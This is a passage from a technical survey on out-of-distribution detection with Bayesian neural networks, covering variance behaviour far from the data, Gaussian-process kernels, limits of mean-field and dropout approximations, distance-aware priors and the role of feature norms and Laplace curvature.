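Linearising the probability instead of sampling it gives a worse estimate of its variance far from the data. The linear estimate is $(p(1-p))^2$ times the logit variance, where $p$ is the probability from the single trained network. At $x = 10$ with a weight variance of 8, this gives about $3\times 10^{-15}$, while the true value is 0.17. The estimate is so small because $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially with distance, while the logit variance grows only quadratically.

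A detector that has to catch very distant inputs should therefore use logit variance. But the growth of this variance is weak evidence for the posterior, because any Gaussian with some spread in the direction $u$ produces it, even one that no data have influenced. The unnormalised Mahalanobis score also grows quadratically when the features do. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a related theorem, which gives conditions under which a density fitted to a ReLU network's features falls to zero as the input grows. Normalised features instead approach $u/\lVert u\rVert$, so the Mahalanobis++ score levels off, possibly on either side of the threshold. If every feature is zero along some direction, neither logit variance nor the Mahalanobis score grows there.

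### Far from the data and far from the boundary

Distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary have different effects on probability variance. For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might have weights with mean (2, 0) and independent variances of 0.5. At the mean weights, its boundary is the vertical axis. Different draws of the weights tilt this line by different amounts, so the predicted class of points in a wedge on either side of it varies between draws.

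Along the boundary, half the networks choose each class and the probability variance tends to 0.25, its maximum. At right angles to the boundary, the variance tends to 0.002. Far from the origin, it exceeds 0.1 only within about 25 degrees of the boundary, which is 28% of all directions. In the other 72%, moving an input further away doesn't make the classifier look uncertain, because nearly all plausible boundaries put the input on the same side. This confidence is justified, assuming the true boundary is a straight line. Grünefeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear problem with two crossing boundaries, where their gradient-based estimate of probability variance peaked along the boundaries.

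Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a general version for ReLU classifiers. As a single input variable grows, such as a laboratory value moving far outside its usual range, maximum probability, probability variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values. This holds for a single network, an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, provided that every logit of every network keeps changing with that variable.

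They illustrated it with two interlocking crescents of points. Uncertainty was constant over large, open-ended areas stretching away from the data. The exceptions were regions along the decision boundaries, which were larger when the networks differed more. These regions were widest for an anchored ensemble, whose training procedure encourages its members to differ. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which later discussed these plots, adds that probability variance hardly differed across the input space except in the anchored ensemble. Mutual information was low around the data, but also in a tube-shaped region that continued into areas without data.

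Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't detect OOD inputs reliably. Their theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a score that settles at a fixed value can still settle above the threshold, as probability variance does in the second case of the table. The theorem also doesn't cover logit variance. It does show that these four scores can't be counted on to keep rising with distance until they cross the threshold. There is also evidence of failure on real data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on medical records with clinically relevant groups of OOD patients, and almost none gave convincing results.

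### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence far from the data would fall to chance if the logit's standard deviation grew faster than its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding a random function with mean zero to the network's output.

In one dimension, the function is a weighted sum of ReLU units that switch on at evenly spaced points along the axis. A unit that switches on at $c$ contributes $x - c$ beyond that point. As the spacing shrinks, with the variance of each weight shrinking in proportion, the variance at a positive $x$ becomes

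$$\tau^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\tau^2x^3}{3}$$

where $\tau^2$ now sets the size of the added variance. A finite network has a last unit to switch on, after which its variance grows only quadratically. Here new units keep switching on, so the variance grows cubically. The ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{x}$. With $C$ classes, the probability of each tends to $1/C$.

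For the one-dimensional classifier with weight variance 0.5, setting $\tau^2 = 0.3$ adds $0.1x^3$ to the logit variance. Confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.73 at $x = 100$ and is 0.53 at $x = 10{,}000$. Near the origin the added variance is tiny, so predictions on ID data barely change, but it also does little to help detect OOD inputs close to the ID data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add the same kind of function to the hidden layers, after standardizing each feature with its training mean and standard deviation. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and no OOD images for tuning, this lowered average FPR95 only from 29.8% to 29.6%.

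The added variance is a constant times the average cubed absolute value of these standardised features. A Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean that ignores correlations is the sum of the squares of the same features. Far from the data, the extension's behaviour therefore comes from a distance score much like the baseline, added to the parameter-posterior variance.

### A comparison on synthetic data

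In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six classifiers on two-dimensional data whose true class probabilities they knew. Both classes formed clouds around the origin, with most points within 20 or 30 units of it. The near OOD test points lay 80 to 120 units from the origin, and the far OOD points lay 700 to 1,000 units away. Four of the classifiers were ReLU networks that expressed uncertainty in different ways, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. One of the other two was a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions.

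On both OOD sets, the ReLU networks mostly gave probabilities close to 1, with a standard deviation near zero across networks or samples. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty. The theorems predict the networks' result when the posterior is narrow relative to its mean. The experiment measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the probability, so it doesn't show whether the logits differed across networks or samples.

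An extreme probability can also be correct. In the outer part of the second dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process's probabilities stayed too close to 0.5. The Gaussian process also wasn't always uncertain far from the data. When both classes had the same distribution, fitting its settings to more and more data drove its uncertainty towards zero everywhere.

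Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off, sometimes increased the networks' uncertainty on OOD inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the few datasets and methods they tested.

### Bounded and unbounded inputs

Theorems about limits at infinity have little bearing on images, because pixel values have a maximum. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a photograph with a fully white pixel can't be scaled up at all. No camera could produce noise multiplied by 2,000. A photograph of a new class differs from the training images in how its pixels are arranged, and often has about the same overall brightness. The theorems don't cover inputs within the allowed range, so they can't be used to predict whether the posterior variance will be high for such a photograph.

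Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, but they also found overconfidence within the range of valid pixel values. When they clipped the scaled noise to this range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Scaling a uniform noise image by 28.1, the median factor for the house-number network, and then clipping it sets about 96% of its values to the maximum, so the image is nearly white. Ordinary noise was less of a problem, as confidence separated it from ID images with an AUROC of between 0.672 and 0.998, depending on the training set. When they searched for the most confidently classified image near each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, the AUROC dropped to 0.035 or less. An engineer therefore has to look for confident mistakes well within the range of valid images.

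The limits matter more for inputs such as time, income or a sensor reading, which can go far beyond their training range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem of Hein and colleagues to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the time of a forecast. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years after the last observations given to the model.

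The limits also depend on the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread, which removes most information about the size of a very large input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded for all inputs, while without it the output can grow without limit. Outputs also levelled off in the paper's experiments with ordinary networks. If a network discards the size of its input, logit variance does not grow with that size, so even this score can stay below the threshold.

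To check a detector, an engineer can multiply held-out ID inputs by 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest values the application could produce, and plot the score against the 95% threshold. Scaling one variable at a time covers the case that Ulmer and Cinà analysed. The detector fails the check if its score levels off below the threshold. For a two-class classifier that uses probability variance, the engineer can spot this failure early from the ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation. Once the standard deviation is large, a ratio above 2.3 or below −2.3 means a confidence above 0.99 and a probability variance below 0.01.

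## Checking the prior, the architecture and the approximation

Exact Bayesian inference can leave no uncertainty about OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning show this with a model that contains only two hypotheses, which give different outputs at every input. Once the training data rule out one hypothesis, the model is certain everywhere, including in regions without training data.

For example, let the hypotheses be $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1$, equally probable at first, with label noise of standard deviation 0.5. The variance of the output starts at 0.25 at every input. If $g$ is right, after ten labels it is typically about 500 million times as probable as $h$, wherever the labelled inputs lie. The variance then falls to about $2\times10^{-9}$ at every input. Because it is the same everywhere, it cannot distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from others, and its AUROC is 0.5. Henning, D'Angelo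 and Grewe first gave this argument in a workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021).

A neural network can represent many functions, but the variance is still low in a region without training data if most of the posterior probability belongs to functions that agree there. Among functions that fit the training data equally well, the posterior keeps the proportions of the prior. The prior over parameters and the architecture together determine these proportions, and an approximation to the posterior can distort them.

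### When the variance follows the data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. In regression with noise variance $s^2$, the posterior variance has an exact formula:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x^*) \mid \mathcal{D}] = k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, k(x^*, x_i)$$

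The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is how much the data reduce it. The weights $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs and the noise variance but not on the labels.

D'Angelo and Henning identify two conditions under which this variance is low where training data are dense and high where they are sparse. The prior variance $k(x^*, x^*)$ must be the same everywhere, and the covariance $k(x^*, x_i)$ must fall as the distance between $x^*$ and $x_i$ grows. The sum subtracted from the prior variance then resembles a kernel density estimate, which adds up bumps centred on the data points, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the density.

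With a single training point $x_1$, the formula becomes

$$k(x^*, x^*) - \frac{k(x^*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + s^2}$$

The table applies it to a training point at $x = 1$ with noise variance 0.1. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$ with length scale $\ell = 1$, meets both conditions. The linear kernel, $xx'$, which describes the model $f(x) = wx$ with a prior variance of 1 on $w$, meets neither. The last column is for an infinitely wide layer of ReLU units whose weights and biases have a prior variance of 1, after the usual scaling by width.

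| Input $x$ | Distance from the training point | RBF | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 3.51 |

The RBF variance depends only on the distance from the training point and levels off at 1. The linear variance is lowest at 0, where there are no data, because every line through the origin gives the same value there. It is as low at −1 as at the training point, since $w$ determines both outputs. The ReLU variance is low near the training point but differs between −1 and 3, which are equally far from that point, because its prior variance, $1.5 + x^2/2$, grows with distance from the origin.

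The analogy with density is loose even for the RBF kernel, whose variance is better understood as a measure of distance from the nearest data. Increasing the number of labels at $x = 1$ from one to ten reduces the variance there from 0.09 to 0.01, but one unit away it reduces the variance only from 0.67 to 0.64. D'Angelo and Henning also treat the weights $\beta_i$ as never negative, although they can be negative. With training points at 0 and 1, for example, the point at 0 has a weight of −0.26 for an input at 2.

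### From kernels to networks

When the weights come from the prior, the output of a wide layer is a sum of many small, independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the output becomes Gaussian as the width grows, and the network becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. The Gaussian process gives the exact posterior variance of an infinitely wide network without sampling, so any failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs comes from the prior and the architecture.

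D'Angelo and Henning used this to compare architectures on a regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Networks with cosine units gave a variance much like that of the RBF kernel, low in the clusters and high elsewhere. The variance of the ReLU network followed the clusters less well. With RBF units, each of which responds only to inputs near its own centre, the variance followed the clusters but fell towards the edge of the plot. The prior places most of the centres near the origin, so an input very far from it activates hardly any units, and the outputs of the sampled networks differ little.

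Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave similar patterns, even at moderate widths, and so did a classification version of the problem. A harder test used 50 training points in two concentric rings. The centre and the gap between the rings contained no training points, so a good detector should flag both. The RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain in both places, while the ReLU networks were not.

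Other work changes the activation function to make the prior stationary, meaning that its covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) introduces activation functions that give local stationarity, which holds only within a limited region. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) uses periodic ones to extend this to the whole input space. Away from the data, such a model returns to its prior, so its uncertainty rises to the prior level. Both papers report better OOD uncertainty with these activation functions.

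### The scale of the weights

The same architecture can behave differently under two weight priors. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a one-dimensional curve with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, once with a fixed prior variance for every weight and once with the variance divided by the width of the layer. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

The difference arises because each unit sums contributions from all units in the layer below. With a fixed weight variance of 1, each layer of 50 ReLU units multiplies the variance by about 25. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate that a network with four such layers has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, for data whose scale is about 1. A high variance on OOD inputs may then reflect only the arbitrary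 scale of the prior.

One could instead decide how the functions should behave and then derive a weight prior from that. The ridgelet prior does this by matching a network to a chosen Gaussian process, but the match holds only within a region that the engineer specifies in advance. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the region can cover the OOD inputs only if the engineer knows where those inputs will lie, and they compare this requirement to training on OOD data.

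### Handwritten digits

To test the kernels on images, D'Angelo and Henning split a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as telling 0 from 1. They treated each task as regression with labels −1 and 1, so that the posterior was exact, and used 1,000 training images. The OOD inputs were the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. They averaged the results over the five tasks.

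| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The RBF kernel no longer had an advantage here. On other digits, most kernels performed about equally, and the results varied more between tasks than between kernels. On clothing, ReLU did better than any RBF kernel. Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of similarity between images, so some OOD images lie closer to the training data than some ID test images do. No length scale solves this problem, because a short one makes the model uncertain about ID images too and a long one makes it confident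 about some OOD images.

For the infinitely wide ReLU network, D'Angelo and Henning also show an ID digit with much higher variance than an OOD picture of clothing. They chose the most uncertain ID image and the least uncertain OOD image, so the comparison shows only that the two groups overlap. More seriously, they found that the points of lowest variance in two-dimensional slices through image space barely resembled digits, so the variance was not tracking the training distribution even though the AUROC was high.

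### Generalising well and staying uncertain

Prior knowledge that improves predictions can remove the uncertainty that a detector relies on. Suppose an engineer knows that the true function repeats with period $2\pi$ and chooses a kernel that permits only such functions. A label at $x = 1$ then also constrains the output at $1 + 2\pi \approx 7.3$. In the example with noise variance 0.1, the posterior variance there is 0.09, the same as at the training point, while the RBF kernel gives 1.00.

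D'Angelo and Henning compared the two kernels on 35 noisy observations of a sine curve. The periodic kernel had an average squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. It also had the higher marginal likelihood, a common criterion for choosing a model, defined as the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. An engineer who used either measure would therefore choose the periodic kernel, whose variance does not indicate where the data lie.

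If the function really is periodic, the confident predictions far from the training data are correct, so the conflict matters less when the aim is to catch wrong predictions, as Guerin and colleagues propose. With that aim, the danger is a prior that is wrong outside the training range, where there are no training labels to correct it.

### Uncertainty between clusters

An approximation can remove uncertainty that the exact posterior has. Mean-field variational inference, for example, treats the weights as independent Gaussians. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, neither this method nor Monte Carlo dropout can represent a large rise in variance between two regions of low variance.

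For dropout applied to the hidden units, the variance is a convex function of the input, so on a line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. For independent Gaussian weights, the variance at a point between the ends is at most the sum of the two end variances if the line passes through the origin and the point is closer to the origin than both ends. A similar bound holds on lines that cross one of the coordinate planes at a right angle. These limits come from the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove them.

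The reason is easiest to see when the first layer is fixed. The output is then a weighted sum of ReLU units $\psi_i(x)$, and independent weights $w_i$ give

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\psi_i(x)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b]$$

where $b$ is the output bias. Each squared ReLU is convex, so the sum is convex too. Correlated weights add cross terms that can be negative.

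For example, three units that switch on at −1, 0 and 1, with weights $t$, $-2t$ and $t$, form a tent of height $t$ that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. If $t$ has variance 1, the output has variance 1 at $x = 0$ and none at −1 or 1, where the data are. An approximation that keeps the variances of the three weights, which are 1, 4 and 1, but treats the weights as independent still gives a variance of 1 at 0, but gives $2^2 + 4 = 8$ at 1. To fit the data at 1, the approximation must shrink the weight variances, which also removes the uncertainty at 0.

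A convex variance can be correct, as it is in exact linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore checked how the exact posterior behaves on two clusters of data in two dimensions, using a network with 50 ReLU units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher variance between the clusters than at the data. Mean-field inference and dropout gave variance no higher between the clusters than at the data.

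This is compatible with the poor results that D'Angelo and Henning report for ReLU networks, because the rise in variance can be small. With training points at −1 and 1 and the kernels from the table, the variance at 0 is 0.40 for the RBF kernel and 0.12 for the ReLU kernel, compared with 0.09 at the training points. Reducing the noise variance to 0.01 makes the ReLU rise clearer, from 0.01 at the training points to 0.09 at 0.

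### Depth and correlated weights

Foong and colleagues prove that two hidden layers remove these limits in principle, because both approximations can then match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. For mean-field inference, one unit in the second layer computes the mean, and another computes the standard deviation and connects to the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The dropout result holds only if the inputs are never dropped. If they are, dropout cannot give low variance at two points with very different predictions, whatever the depth.

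Training did not find these solutions. In networks of up to four layers, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small. Foong and colleagues also started training from weights that already gave the right rise in standard deviation between the clusters, and optimisation removed it. The variational objective is therefore at least part of the cause. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, reports that a three-layer mean-field network showed significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did.

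The error affects how real inputs rank. Foong and colleagues trained models on five points from a 14-dimensional dataset about ship engines, then added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest variance. With the infinitely wide network, this reduced the test error to 0.04, against 0.12 for points chosen at random. With one-layer mean-field inference, the test error was 0.94, against 0.15 for random points, because the method selected no points from whole clusters near the middle of the data.

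The linearised Laplace approximation keeps correlations between weights and does better here. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested it with 50 tanh units on a sine curve with two clusters of inputs. Its uncertainty was low at the data and high between the clusters, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. However, ReLU units caused problems for the linearisation. The diagonal version of Laplace has independent weights, so the one-layer limit applies to it too.

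Recent results also favour correlated weights, though less clearly. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses one variance for directions in weight space that leave the training loss unchanged and another for the remaining directions. On a toy curve, VIKING's variance rose at the edge of the data and beyond, while samples from IVON, a mean-field method, gave little indication of where the data were. With clothing images as ID data and digits as OOD data, VIKING had an AUROC of 0.898 and IVON 0.801. With digits as ID data and handwritten letters as OOD data, IVON was slightly ahead, at 0.918 against 0.913.

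Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product of two smaller random matrices, which makes its entries dependent. They trained on air-quality records from Beijing and used records from Guangzhou as OOD data. Their method's AUROC was 0.710, against 0.492 for mean-field inference and 0.730 for an ensemble of five networks. On hospital records, with adults as ID and newborns as OOD data, its lead over mean-field inference was smaller (0.802 against 0.770). The smaller matrices also restrict which functions the network can represent, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of correlation between weights.

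### Distance-aware priors

A direct remedy is to make the prior wider for inputs that lie far from the training data. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, give every weight a prior standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 + e^{\phi}\, d(x^*)$$

where $d(x^*)$ is the distance from the features of the new input to those of the nearest training input. The distance is zero at every training input, so the method leaves ordinary training unchanged. Afterwards, the engineer sets $\phi$ so that the model reaches a desired level of uncertainty on OOD inputs. Reweighting samples from the original posterior avoids a new round of inference for every input.

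Widening the prior has little effect on weights that the data determine. In the linear example with one training point, raising the prior standard deviation of $w$ from 1 to 10 increases the variance at $x = 3$ only from 0.82 to 0.90 and leaves it at 0 at $x = 0$. The same change raises the variance of a weight that the data do not constrain from 1 to 100. The method therefore relies on the network having many undetermined weights that affect the output for the new input.

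The main objection to this is that the engineer builds in the result by deciding that distance should produce uncertainty, choosing the distance and setting the strength of the effect. If the variance then detects OOD inputs, much of its success is due to $d(x^*)$, which could serve as a score without any posterior.

Arguably, every prior contains such assumptions, including the RBF kernel, whose variance also rises with distance. The training labels can provide evidence against the RBF kernel's assumption about how quickly the function changes, but not against $\phi$, because the $\phi$ term is zero at every training input. The prior with $\phi$ may still be useful for making predictions less confident far from the data. As an OOD detector, it needs to outperform both the Mahalanobis score and a plain threshold on $d(x^*)$.

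### Checks on toy data

An engineer can run most of these checks in one or two dimensions, with the same activation function, depth, weight prior and posterior approximation as the real model.

1. **Plot the prior.** Draw a thousand networks from the prior and compute the variance of their outputs at each input. Then plot the covariance between pairs of inputs against their distance. A variance that changes across the plot, or a covariance that does not fall with distance, means that the posterior variance will partly reflect position instead of data.
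2. **Leave a gap.** Train on two clusters and compare the variance in the middle with the variance at the data. Repeat the test with both clusters shifted away from the origin, since the ReLU prior treats the origin as special. Two concentric rings make a harder version.
3. **Sample the confident regions.** D'Angelo and Henning suggest drawing inputs with a probability that falls as their variance rises. If these inputs do not resemble the training data, the model is confident in the wrong places. This can expose errors that a fixed set of OOD inputs would miss.
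4. **Cut a gap in real data.** For each input variable in turn, sort the data by that variable, remove the middle third and train on the rest. Foong and colleagues call these "gap splits". In their tests, mean-field inference did well on ordinary splits but failed badly on two datasets with gaps, while linearised Laplace avoided such failures. To test a detector, compute its AUROC with the removed third as OOD data and ordinary held-out inputs as ID data.

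If a model fails the gap test, a reference posterior helps find the cause. For a small regression problem, the reference can be a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or the Gaussian process of the infinitely wide network. If the reference has high predictive variance in the gap and the approximation does not, the approximation is the cause. If both have low variance there, the engineer should change the prior or the activation function.

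The reference can be wrong. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on inputs between −1.7 and 1.7 and tested them beyond that range. With 200 ReLU units, uncertainty did not increase there under either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or mean-field inference. In wide networks, the intervals from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo contained almost none of the true values. Sheinkman and Wade also found intervals that were too narrow within the training range, and they suspect that the sampler failed to explore the whole posterior. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units, mean-field inference returned to the prior regardless of the data. Such a model can look suitably uncertain in the gap, so the engineer should also confirm that it fits the training points. Before attributing a reference's low variance in the gap to the prior, it is worth running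 several chains from different starting points and checking that they give the same variance there.

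## Checking that the features separate new inputs from old ones

The last-layer variance $\varphi^\top C\varphi$ depends on the input only through its features $\varphi$, so even an exact posterior over the last layer's weights can't flag an input whose features match those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score has the same weakness.

Training does little to make a network separate OOD inputs from the training data. The loss depends only on the predicted labels, so the network can discard any information that doesn't help distinguish the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. They then used photographs of dogs as OOD inputs. Dogs differ from vehicles in much the same ways as cats do, and their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis score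 had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect for last-layer variance, using a regression network with ten synthetic input variables. The paper compares two groups of OOD inputs that are both far from the training inputs, but only one of the groups is also far from them in feature space.

| Test inputs | Distance to nearest training inputs | Distance to nearest training features | Error of the predicted mean | Last layer's share of the predictive variance |
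|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5% |
| OOD, far in feature space | 5.7 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 72% |
| OOD, close in feature space | 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 18% |

In the last group the error more than doubled, but the last layer still contributed only 18% of the variance. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 43%. Kim and colleagues constructed this group to have features like those of ID inputs, so the result shows how such inputs affect the variance but not how common they are.

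In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained on a single domain, such as medical images, inevitably loses information about that domain. What all the images have in common doesn't help to predict their labels, so a network that compresses its input as far as the labels allow will drop it. In their proof, the features of such a network contain no information about the domain. Real networks don't seem to compress that far, since Yang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, compared with 95% for a score that carried no information.

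### How much the features retain

To find out how much of a detector's error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to predict from an input's features whether the input is ID or OOD. The oracle was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, which a real detector doesn't have. If even the oracle can't separate held-out examples, they call the features indistinguishable and count 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as irreducible error.

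A detector can also fail because it gives weight to irrelevant directions in feature space. To measure this, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the ID and OOD features and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.75 with all features and 0.87 with the best components, and the oracle has 0.94. The score with all features is then 0.25 below a perfect AUROC. Indistinguishable features account for 0.06 of that gap, irrelevant ones for 0.12 and other causes for 0.07.

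On four ImageNet-1k networks, choosing the right components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the right components depend on the OOD data, so an engineer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will occur can't choose them. The 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score, which uses only ID data to discount directions, gave little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD except with ResNets.

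Larger networks retain more of the information that separates new inputs from old ones, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the largest a vision transformer pre-trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data. That model's oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. They conclude that no detector using these features could remove this error. This is too strong, because their oracle is linear. Suppose a single feature is near −5 for one class, near +5 for the other and near 0 for OOD inputs. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 here, while the Mahalanobis score separates the OOD inputs from both classes perfectly. The 5% is therefore an estimate of what the features lack, and a nonlinear score might do better.

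Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap between oracles and detectors in 19 tests on seven datasets. The inputs to the oracle were 77 numbers that describe how a network's representation changes when some of its attention heads are switched off. A linear oracle had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.88, while the detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

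### When variance measures only the feature norm

Last-layer variance can rank inputs wrongly even if their features differ. In a two-class classifier, each training image enters the curvature with weight $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is close to zero if the network classifies the image with near certainty. Once the whole curvature is small compared with the prior precision $\lambda = 1/\tau^2$, only the prior is left in the covariance:

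$$C \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}I, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[f] \approx \frac{\lVert\varphi\rVert^2}{\lambda}$$

The variance now depends only on the feature norm. With a precision of 10, an ID input with norm 20 has a variance of 400/10 = 40, and an OOD input with norm 10 has a variance of 100/10 = 10. The detector would rank the OOD input as more familiar.

Near certainty is not sufficient for this, because the weight penalty limits how certain the network becomes. Suppose $n$ training images share the features $\varphi$ and the label 1. At the MAP estimate $\hat{w}$ the slope of the loss is zero, so $n(1-p)\varphi = \lambda\hat{w}$. Taking the product of both sides with $\varphi$ gives

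$$n(1-p)\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 = \lambda f$$

where $f = \hat{w}^\top\varphi$ is the logit. The curvature in the direction of $\varphi$ is $n\,p(1-p)\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 = \lambda p f$, so it is about $f$ times the prior precision. For a confident network, it can't be negligible next to $\lambda$.

With 5,000 such images, a norm of 20 and a precision of 10, the logit is about 9.9 and the probability is 0.99995. The variance of an ID input is then 400/(10 × 10.9) = 3.7. An OOD input with norm 10, in a direction that no training image uses, has a variance of 10, which is higher than the ID variance, as it should be.

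The order reverses if the Laplace approximation uses a much larger prior precision than training did. If the engineer trains the same classifier with a precision of 0.01, the logit rises to about 16.3 and the curvature falls to 0.16. If the Laplace approximation then uses a precision of 10, the variance is 39 for the ID input and 10 for the OOD input. This mismatch can easily arise because engineers often tune the prior precision after training. Computing the curvature from the average loss instead of the summed loss has the same effect.

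### Whether OOD inputs have smaller norms

The norm misleads the detector only if OOD inputs tend to have smaller norms, and measurements differ on whether they do. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports that ID inputs generally have larger norms. It argues that active ReLU units signal familiar features, so an image without those features activates fewer units. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) agrees that unseen images usually have lower norms, because training increases the norms of the training images. But it also notes that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate a network strongly.

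Müller and Hein measured larger norms for natural OOD photographs in networks both with and without extra pre-training. They point out that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. If the variance has collapsed to the squared norm, a network like theirs would flag some natural OOD photographs but accept a plain black image, because its norm is small.

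### Removing the curvature on purpose

In *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov tested what the curvature contributes by dropping it from $C$, which makes the logit variance exactly $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2/\lambda$. The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet-18. The second row uses the best of their three curvature estimates. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k.

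| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, no posterior | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Identity curvature | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

The curvature is the only part of $C$ that contains the training features, and removing it changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. On ImageNet-200, both posteriors did worse than a single network's highest probability.

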